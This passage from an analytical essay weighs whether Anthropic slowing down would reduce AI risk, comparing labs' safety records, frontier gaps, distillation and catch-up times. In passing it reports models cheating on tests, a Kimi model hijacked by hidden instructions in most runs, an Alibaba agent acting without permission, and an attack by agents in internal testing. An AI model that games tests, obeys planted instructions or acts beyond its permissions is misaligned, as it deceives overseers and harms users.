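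xAI is the clearest case of a less careful rival, because the documents and the tests agree. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and nothing in xAI's procedures that ties a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Its safeguards were the cheapest to break, and its model cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. If xAI replaced Anthropic at the frontier, most of the available evidence suggests that precautions would get worse. But xAI would also have to pass OpenAI and Google to do so.

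The leading companies differ least in their willingness to stop. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks across the industry. Written promises are an imperfect guide to conduct, however. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. Earlier in the year, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted military use of its model. Anthropic accepted a real cost for a principle, but that principle concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons and had little to do with losing control of AI.

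### Chinese developers and Chinese law

None of the three Chinese companies in the index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, has published a safety framework of its own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have, none of them Chinese. The Chinese firms got some credit for signing general safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed these as generic.

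They differ, however. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, does some safety research of its own and has procedures for responding to incidents. Alibaba Cloud was more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' intentions, and reviewers thought it responded properly when one of its AI agents acted without permission. The reviewers found nothing to praise at DeepSeek. The index leaves out Moonshot, whose Kimi models are among the strongest with open weights. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading took control of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

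Publishing a model's weights also changes which precautions its developer can take. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the copies if it later discovers a danger. A Chinese developer could test its open-weight models as thoroughly as Anthropic tests Claude and still have less control over how people use them.

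Chinese law requires some precautions that in the United States are left to company policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Chinese companies must label AI-generated content and report incidents, and that voluntary national standards describe how to manage AI risks. On some indicators, this gave them a firmer baseline than Western companies. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) also require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion. They don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. The measures therefore give the authorities a say over release, but not over what a developer does with a powerful model internally.

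California's law is closer to the concerns of people who fear catastrophe. According to Stelling and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers internal use, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. Chinese companies could be doing just as much without publishing it, but the 2026 index gives little reason to think so. Its reviewers attributed the companies' marks largely to Chinese regulation and described leaving catastrophic risk to the government as "complete passivity".

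The premise that rivals are less careful looks fairly strong for DeepSeek and, with more uncertainty, for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The uncertainty is mostly about how these companies behave. Western reviewers have seen few documents, FAR.AI tested no Chinese model, and a model's poor resistance to hidden instructions is weak evidence about how its developer would handle a model that might escape its control.

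### Whether every lab can be the careful one

A sceptic may object that every lab considers itself the careful one. Each can point to something it does well, such as Anthropic's framework or OpenAI's outside testing, and conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead. They can't all be right, so if each uses this reasoning to justify going faster, most are speeding up the race on a false belief. One of the institute's reviewers similarly accused companies of presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

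The objection is a good reason to ignore what labs say about how they compare with each other, but it doesn't show that they don't differ. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model and found that the cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold. These results don't depend on any lab's opinion of itself, and they put xAI well behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

The same tests do not show that any one lab is the most careful. Anthropic has the best grades for its documents, but OpenAI's model cheats least. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against hidden instructions, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Anthropic can fairly claim to be more careful than xAI, but there is much weaker evidence that it is more careful than OpenAI, which is more likely to take its place.

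These tests also leave out several of the most important precautions. They measure how released models behave, but the July attack came from agents in a developer's internal testing. Outsiders still can't compare how well the companies guard their weights, how thoroughly they test a model before staff use it, or how quickly they would notice an agent misbehaving. Anthropic may be far better than OpenAI at all of this, or no better, and evaluators could find out given the access that both companies promised.

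## How many developers are near the frontier, and what slowing one of them changes

When a leading developer slows down, the time everyone else gains and the chance that the developer loses its lead both depend on how far behind its nearest rival is. Anyone judging the case against slowing Anthropic therefore needs to know how many developers are near the frontier and how large the gaps between them are.

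### Counting the developers

The number of developers near the frontier depends on the measure, the cut-off and the date. On 18 November 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 65, 62 and 61 on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic is alone at the frontier if the cut-off is two points behind the leader, but a cut-off of four points puts three developers there.

These three developers were only weeks apart. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Google took first place on 28 October with a score of 59. Anthropic then beat that score with Claude Fable 5.2, which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical blog post, says was released on 9 November. By 18 November, OpenAI and Google had both passed the frontier of ten days earlier.

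*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also assumes three frontier companies. Some observers counted two. In September, the blogger Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that the others would find it hard to catch up. Google took first place about six weeks later, so a developer that seems to have fallen behind can return to the frontier with a single release.

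A six-month cut-off is harder to apply. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so six months equals seven points. It also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take seven months. The two estimates differ probably because the frontier has recently moved faster than its trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when it was released in November 2025, with a score that now stands at 153, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. The best score is now 173, a rise of 20 points in a year. A developer eight points behind is therefore within the six-month cut-off if the lag is measured in actual months, but just outside it if the lag is calculated from the trend.

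This matters most for Chinese companies, which make many of the strongest open-weight models. Freedom Bunker reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on another ranking, the Respan Index, about two months after Astra's release. But in October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. There is also some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which Epoch AI thinks could make the gap look smaller than it is. Since 2023, the best Chinese models have been four to fourteen months behind, and seven on average, so they fall within a six-month cut-off at some times and not at others.

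Meta and xAI are the disputed American cases. The best evidence for Meta comes from user votes on Arena. In the week of 9 to 15 November, IT之家 listed Meta's Muse Wonder third overall with 1511 points, just ahead of Anthropic's best model at 1507. But no OpenAI model reached the top ten that week, so the ranking is weak evidence that Meta is near the frontier. IT之家 also cautions that the votes reflect users' preferences and don't test absolute ability. In front-end coding votes, Meta's best model came eighth, 115 points behind Anthropic's. xAI had no model in the top ten on either list. Meta is probably borderline at six months and xAI probably falls outside, though user votes alone can't settle either case.

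| Cut-off behind the leader | Developers inside it in mid-November 2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Six months | Those three, and possibly Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai | 3 to 7 |
| Twelve months | Probably all of those and xAI | About 8 |

If one of the Chinese companies counts as near the frontier, the others probably do too. On Arena's overall list, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within five points of one another.

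All of this concerns released models. Freedom Bunker reports that in November, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than any they had shipped. If that is right and Google has nothing similar, there may be only two developers near the frontier.

### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay on top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 and stayed on top for 16 days.

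These figures count models, so they include cases where a company replaced its own leading model. Changes between companies are more useful for estimating how soon a rival would replace a particular developer. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 such changes from March 2023 to November 2026. GPT-4 held the lead for most of the first year, so all 12 happened in about 33 months, or roughly one every three months.

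Amodei gave a similar estimate. According to Freedom Bunker, he wrote in November that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. He had a reason to describe the gaps as small, because he was arguing that Anthropic's six-week delay was "very substantial", but Epoch's data broadly support him.

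Still, a short time at the top doesn't prove that the leader was only just ahead. A model loses first place when a rival releases a better one, and companies choose release dates for many reasons. The rival may have had its model for months, or the leader may have had a stronger one in reserve. Some of the changes in first place may also be noise. Epoch AI gives o1 a 90% confidence interval of about 141 to 144 and Gemini 2.5 Pro one of about 143 to 147, so it's not certain that Google's model was better. At the usual rate, two months of progress is a little over two points, which is less than the width of either interval, so Epoch's index can't reliably show that a company is two months ahead.

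### One developer's delay, worked through

Suppose developer A is two months ahead of B and three months ahead of C, and all three advance at the same speed. If A reached a dangerous capability on 1 January, B would reach it on 1 March and C on 1 April.

If A delays by six weeks, it reaches the capability in the middle of February. A is still first, so the capability arrives six weeks later than it would have. If A delays by six months, it gets there third, on 1 July, when B has had the capability for four months and C for three. The capability first arrives only two months later than it would have, because B still reaches it on 1 March.

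In general, if A delays by d and its nearest rival is g behind:

time bought = the smaller of d and g

A falls behind only if its delay (d) is longer than its lead (g). Until then, each week of delay holds back the frontier by a week. Further delay puts A further behind without holding back the frontier any more. So if A slows down alone, and cares only about holding back the frontier and staying first, it should delay for slightly less than its lead.

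A six-week delay would keep A in first place but cut the time it has the capability to itself from two months to about two weeks. That would leave A less time to warn others or help fix software flaws, so someone who values A's lead mainly for this early warning has reason to object to the delay.

The result also depends on A being the leader. If B delays by six months and A carries on, the frontier still arrives on 1 January. B's delay may still be worthwhile because it leaves one fewer company with a dangerous model for a while, but it gives nobody more time to prepare for the first such model. In September, OpenAI was slightly ahead of Anthropic on Epoch's index. If the index was right and public models matched internal ones, a pause by Anthropic then would not have delayed the frontier.

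Anthropic began its own delay of at least six weeks in November, when it was ahead on public measures. If its true lead was two months, the delay sets the frontier back by up to six weeks and Anthropic stays in front. If its lead was two weeks, the frontier is set back by two weeks and Anthropic drops to second. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension could still make its model safer, but it would hold back the frontier only while some of Anthropic's lead remained.

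### More rivals and different gaps

The table applies the same rule to other invented cases.

| Rivals' distance behind A | If A delays by six weeks | If A delays by six months |
|---|---|---|
| One rival, 12 months | 6 weeks bought, A first | 6 months bought, A first |
| Two rivals, 2 and 3 months | 6 weeks bought, A first | 2 months bought, A third |
| Four rivals, 2, 3, 4 and 5 months | 6 weeks bought, A first | 2 months bought, A fifth |
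| Two rivals, 2 weeks and 3 months | 2 weeks bought, A second | 2 weeks bought, A third |

The nearest rival limits how much time A can gain. Extra rivals further back don't change that limit, only how far A falls if it waits too long. A crowded field matters because it makes a close rival more likely.

If each rival is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to six months behind A, the average distance from A to the nearest of n rivals is 6/(n + 1) months. That is two months with two rivals, the narrow count for November, and less than one month with six, the widest count. A six-week delay would therefore be shorter than A's average lead with two rivals but longer than its average lead with six. Real developers aren't spaced at random, so these figures are only rough, but they show why it matters whether the count includes Meta and the Chinese companies.

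Agreement with a rival also changes the result. If A and B both delay by six months, C limits the world's gain to three months. If C joins too, the world gains the full six and the developers stay in the same order. Amodei similarly wrote in his September essay that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The assumption of equal speed may also be wrong. Suppose A advances twice as fast as B. After a six-month delay, A is four months behind, measured at B's rate of progress, and it catches up four months after it resumes. A then loses its lead only temporarily, though this could still matter if something important happens in those four months. There is some reason to take this case seriously, because METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range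 of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Globaia. But METR compared Anthropic only with its own past, and without a similar study of OpenAI or Google, nobody outside the companies can say whether Anthropic is now faster than they are.

### Why replaceability cuts both ways

If A shut down, B would reach the dangerous capability on 1 March, two months after A would have. So A can gain the world at most two months by stopping. A's presence also speeds up the frontier by at most two months, as long as its rivals' speed doesn't depend on A.

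A company that defends its place at the front may say both that stopping would achieve little because rivals are right behind it, and that the world is safer because it leads. The first claim is true only if the gap is small, and a small gap weakens the second. B will have the same capability in two months whatever A does, and will take whatever precautions it chooses, so A has two months to do any good that depends on being first.

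Both statements can be true if two months matter a great deal. They might if a small lead in AI research compounds into a permanent one, or if A can use the time to fix flaws that B's customers would otherwise exploit. A might also affect how B behaves. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the closeness of the rivals supports none of them.

Similarly, critics who say that Anthropic's work greatly speeds up AI have to believe either that it is far ahead or that it makes other developers go faster. If neither is true, Anthropic does little harm by staying at the frontier, and leaving would not help much.

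OpenAI and Google are already building frontier models, so it can be misleading to say they would "replace" Anthropic if it left. They would each move up a place, but no new developer would have to appear. This matters if every company at the frontier adds some danger of its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total risk is about 5.9%, and it falls to about 4% if one leaves and the others carry on as before. AI Futures Project treats risk in roughly this way when it divides a total across three companies, for an average of about 1% a month each.

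On this view, a company can add to the risk even if it is more careful than its rivals. To justify staying at the frontier, it has to reduce the danger from the others by more than it adds. A two-month lead may or may not be enough to do that. If the next company is OpenAI, whose precautions look fairly similar to Anthropic's, which of the two leads probably matters less than how each behaves.

### Whether an extra competitor speeds up the rest

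The argument so far assumes that rivals move at the same speed whatever A does. Critics of Anthropic often reject this assumption. Mowshowitz argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too, and Amodei partly agrees, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a company that withdraws also slows its rivals, which delays the frontier by more than the company's lead over them.

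Even a modest effect on a rival's speed could matter over a long period. Suppose A would reach some capability in 12 months and B in 14. If A withdraws and B keeps its speed, the capability arrives two months later. If A's withdrawal makes B 10% slower, B takes about 15.6 months, and the delay is 3.6 months. If A were 24 months away and B 26, the same slowdown would make the delay almost five months. The delay from B's slowdown grows with the time B needs, while the gap between A and B stays at two months, so for distant capabilities the slowdown may add more delay than the gap does.

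B could also speed up, for example by hiring A's staff or winning its customers. In the 12-month case, if B became 5% faster, the world would gain only 1.3 months. If it became more than about 17% faster, the capability would arrive sooner than if A had stayed. The reply therefore depends on whether rivals would speed up or slow down, and by how much. Nobody seems to have measured either.

The history of Epoch's index is consistent with the critics' view but doesn't confirm it. GPT-4 led for a year with no close rival. Since then the lead has changed often, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with the 6 points a year that Epoch finds for models without reasoning training. But developers learned to train reasoning models in the same period, and Epoch dates the faster trend from the first of them. More competition may have brought that advance sooner, or a technical advance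 may have made it easier for several companies to compete, and the index can't distinguish between these explanations.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international effort to pace development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone. They are well placed to know, but they are describing pressure from all their rivals combined. If Anthropic left, OpenAI would still have Google close behind it, and the pressure might hardly change. One company leaving would probably reduce the pressure more if there were two companies at the frontier than if there were five.

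The timing of releases and price cuts is weak evidence of how competition affects the speed of development. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI may well have timed its announcement to compete, but it must have finished most of the work long before. PYMNTS describes a price cut by OpenAI in October as an answer to Google's new model, but by its own dates OpenAI's cheaper model came out two days before Google's announcement. Cases like these suggest that competition affects when companies announce things and what they charge.

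A leader might also speed up its rivals because they can copy its methods or train on its models' outputs. If it slowed, they would have less to copy. AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow Chinese developers for this reason, but it is considering a case where all the American companies slow together. If only one of them slows, followers can still copy from the other two.

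The simple rule is probably close to right for a delay as short as Anthropic's six weeks, because rivals have little time to change their plans. In a year-long pause or after a permanent exit, they have time to change how much they invest and how much risk they accept, so the effect on their speed matters more. The two-month gap in the example is then a poor guide to how much time one company's withdrawal would gain.

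## How fast followers catch up, and how much they depend on the leader

A rival is more likely to slow down when the leader does if it learns a lot from the leader. Copying helps a follower catch up but not take the lead, because a developer that has caught up has nobody left to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare Chinese labs to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

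Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a developer with less compute could compete. Such a developer could find better methods of its own, reproduce the leader's methods, or train on the output of the leader's models. Only finding its own methods gives it a chance of overtaking the leader, though a developer that has nearly caught up needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead.

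A follower that only catches up is already a problem if the danger comes from many people having a capability. For the danger to come from a careless developer being in front, the follower also has to be able to advance the frontier alone.

### Measured catch-up times

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four months covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the frontier was not clearly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. That rule favors the open model, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher.

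Epoch AI's average for Chinese models is longer, at seven months, and individual catch-up times vary a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though R1 did not fully match it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. NDTV reports these figures without mentioning that they cover only cyber tasks. The upper estimate of seven months matches Epoch AI's October figure for open-weight models in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

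Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, fitted curves to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can handle. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, it found that open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months. Open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in about eleven months. But a follower that copies the leader can grow faster until it catches up, so its faster growth is poor evidence that it will overtake. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

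Estimates of the lag can differ even for a single model. DeepSeek's technical paper put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the center probably has a political agenda, and DeepSeek has an interest in appearing close to the frontier.

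Tuning to public tests may hide much of the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Testing could also overstate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve weaker versions.

The gap has probably widened since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the best Chinese model at 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. Some of the change in points comes from new tests that the Chinese models do badly on.

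### Why release dates can understate the gap

Almost all these estimates date a capability from the day a model became public. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, uses it internally, and starts selling it in March. If a follower releases an equally good model in October, the gap between the releases is seven months, but the leader will have had the capability for nine.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds two months to the US lead because, it argues, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The two months are the writer's own estimate. The right correction changes over time, because a leader's advantage will appear to shrink if it starts holding models back for longer, even if its research is going as fast as before.

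### What a follower takes from the leader

ChinaTalk calls all the advantages of coming second "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else. The most discussed is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from, so they rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. Hindustan Times reports that US firms now use more than half their computing power on such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower can skip some of that trial and error by training on the stronger model's solutions.

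The savings from distillation can be large on narrow tasks. In one experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from R1, DeepSeek's most powerful model. Epoch AI looked for broader evidence and tentatively concluded that distillation could cut a developer's compute needs several-fold. But small models learn less this way. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Followers probably also need to do their own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many settings.

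Followers also benefit from published methods and from knowing that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would have to train a model with it, which might take three months. Leaders can also learn from what followers publish.

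Training data gets cheaper with age. US labs pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and they buy reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. ChinaTalk writes that suppliers often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later. In its hypothetical example of two identical labs, one waits, pays a tenth of the price, and spends the savings on something else.

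The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also keeps falling, by severalfold a year and possibly tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a much higher rate for followers, but commenters there objected that newer models are more heavily tuned to benchmarks. At a tenfold fall each year, a follower with a fixed budget one-sixteenth of the leader's could train a model as capable as the leader's current one after about 14 months. At a fourfold fall, it would take two years. If one company paused, only its own contribution to these efficiency gains would stop.

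Open weights give a follower the entire model to study and build on. US frontier companies mostly keep their best weights private, so the labs that learn from each other this way are largely Chinese, and they also distil from one another (Beren, 2026, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*). Open weights also spread capabilities to everyone else, but more slowly than the release date suggests, because the best open models need so much hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the top. Anthropic says that labs in China seem to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models private.

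Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them, but they move in both directions between leaders and followers. Epoch estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices, so the leaders may well gain more knowledge this way than they lose. Theft could have the greatest effect, because someone who stole the weights of a finished model would match it almost immediately, though they would still have to learn how to build the next one.

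### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the top US labs' lead over Chinese labs, according to ChinaTalk. IFP starts from the finding that the top US labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate how much of that lead distillation recovers.

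The arithmetic is easier to see in doublings. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times the compute. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, likewise compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch measures.

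Under the formula, the expected lead would fall by only about three months if the true compute ratio were 8 instead of 16. But the result also depends on whose compute is compared. An older analysis, AI Futures Project's *Why America wins*, argued that the compute in a single project matters most, and that China could catch up by concentrating its chips better than the United States does. If doing so cut the ratio from 16 to 4, the expected lead would halve even without distillation.

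The share that IFP attributes to distillation is less certain. Epoch found that models distilled from R1 had compute savings of several-fold on a science test and several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Distillation would recover about three months if it were equivalent to only doubling compute, and almost ten if it were equivalent to using eight times as much. Epoch's guess of a several-fold saving fits IFP's factor of four, but both draw on the R1 results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

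ChinaTalk thinks IFP's figure is too low for drafting as a whole, because it leaves out cheap data, stolen secrets and other channels. Its headline estimate is that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting, before adding two months for late public release. Those two months bring the present gap to about nine months and the gap without drafting to at least 15.5, which is more than the 13 months that compute alone would explain. Both adjustments can be right if US labs also get more out of each chip. ChinaTalk considers this likely, since US labs can run more experiments and probably have the best staff.

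Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited in Hindustan Times, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and tightening chip controls, but it is campaigning for those policies.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

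In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of harvesting Claude's outputs. Toner (2026), who heads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, told the US Senate in April that the three firms had used about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and focused on agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself.

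Anthropic's next report, in September, described a much larger effort in which five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months, over 151 million of them by Alibaba, according to Hindustan Times. These are Anthropic's own counts, and several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation. Message counts are also weak evidence of how much a model improved. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert judged the likely effect of the campaigns disclosed in February to be very mixed. He writes that most distillation is fairly benign work, such as cleaning up existing data. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, takes the practice more seriously, partly because generating the data on US hardware frees Chinese developers' scarce chips for other work.

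Both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own test attackers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1%. Anthropic has also begun charging for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, and the new measures might reduce its revenue by about 5–7%. Its willingness to risk that much revenue suggests that it believes distillation matters.

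ChinaTalk gives several reasons to doubt that the effect will last. A grey market resells access to Claude, and some sellers also offer their customers' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When Claude writes software on a customer's machine, the customer sees every action it takes. A follower can train on those actions without the hidden reasoning, and check the resulting code by running it. This makes distillation hardest to stop in coding, which is also the skill most useful for automating AI research.

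If the countermeasures work, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year. But US officials have also been restricting Chinese firms' access to rented chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai allegedly delayed releases for lack of them. A wider gap would therefore not show how much of the earlier progress came from copying.

### Followers that innovate on their own

Chinese labs have made important advances themselves. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading the world in research on making models more efficient, and cites DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs while it runs. US labs can adopt such methods too, especially when the models are open, so these advances don't necessarily narrow the gap, but they do show that Chinese labs could keep improving their models if the leaders paused.

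Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, reportedly banned the company's AI lab from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could close the gap at best and would make it hard to surpass the leader. If ByteDance keeps pace under the ban, estimates of how much followers depend on distillation are probably too high.

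Companies like ByteDance also have data from their other products. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill?* argues that independent labs such as DeepSeek distil because they lack such data, and that large technology companies have much less need to. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling even though Alibaba has plenty of its own data, which counts against this argument. Beren argues more broadly that China has many experts who could write training data as good as what US labs buy. Chinese labs may copy because it is cheaper, and could stop copying if it became difficult or the leaders had nothing new to copy.

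Still, it is unclear how fast followers could advance. Epoch notes that AI labs use most of their computing power for experiments, so a shortage of chips slows the search for new methods as well as the training of large models. Organisations with a lot of compute, chiefly Google and OpenAI, developed many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models. Epoch thinks China is unlikely to close much of the gap in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make more of its own chips.

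### What a delay does to a follower

ChinaTalk's figures can illustrate how a leader's slowdown affects followers that depend on it. Suppose that without a slowdown, the leader would reach a new capability in month 0 and release it immediately. A follower that can copy the released model matches it seven months after release. Working alone, the follower would reach the same capability in month 13.5. It takes whichever route is faster.

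| What the leader does | Leader has the capability | Model is public | Follower matches it | Leader's actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 7 | 7 months |
| Delays release by six months | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 13 | 13 months |
| Delays training by six months | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 13 | 7 months |
| Delays training by ten months | Month 10 | Month 10 | Month 13.5 | 3.5 months |
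| Delays training by 15 months | Month 15 | Month 15 | Month 13.5 | None, 1.5 months behind |

A six-month delay to training sets both the leader and the follower back six months, so the lead stays the same. Beyond 6.5 months, the follower does better working on its own than waiting to copy the leader, and any further delay shortens the lead. A six-month delay to release increases the actual lead to 13 months, because the leader already has the capability while the follower has nothing new to copy, although public rankings would still show a seven-month lead. The leader can also continue its research, so a careful developer that fears losing technical ground has much less reason to object to holding back releases than to pausing training.

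The benefit of a training delay would take time to appear. A follower seven months behind still has seven months of released models to learn from, so it could continue at its usual speed throughout a six-month pause. It would seem to close the gap to about a month, then stall until the leader's next models came out. Anyone watching the rankings during the pause could easily conclude that the pause was letting the follower win.

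The table assumes the follower is fully dependent on the leader. If delaying the leader's training by six months slowed the follower by only three, the follower would catch up in month 10 and the lead would shrink to four months. A delayed release would also help less if the follower stole the model, or learned which approach to try from news of what the model could do.

For a pause to slow the follower, the follower must also have nobody else to copy. If a second US company releases an equally good model in month 2, the follower can copy that one and match it in month 9, however long the first company waits. OpenAI and Google were so close to Anthropic in November that a pause by Anthropic alone would have done little to slow Chinese labs.

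It would probably have done even less to slow OpenAI and Google, the companies most likely to take Anthropic's place. The disclosed distillation campaigns all involve Chinese firms, and the case that followers depend on the leader rests mostly on their shortage of compute. OpenAI and Google have plenty of compute and a record of major advances of their own. They may pick up some ideas from Anthropic, as it does from them, but nothing in the evidence on distillation suggests that they would stall without Anthropic.

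## Where compute, money, customers and staff go when one lab is held back

If Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI and Google would keep going, and they might speed up if they picked up the chips, money, customers and staff that Anthropic gave up or lost. In the earlier example, the rival had to become about 17% faster to cancel out the delay caused by the leader's withdrawal. Who receives the resources also matters, because xAI, probably Meta and at least some Chinese developers look clearly less careful than OpenAI and Google.

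### Compute under contract

Developers rent much of their hardware under multi-year contracts, so a lab that trains less doesn't automatically free any chips for its rivals. By 30 September, Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the largest contracts and their exit terms.

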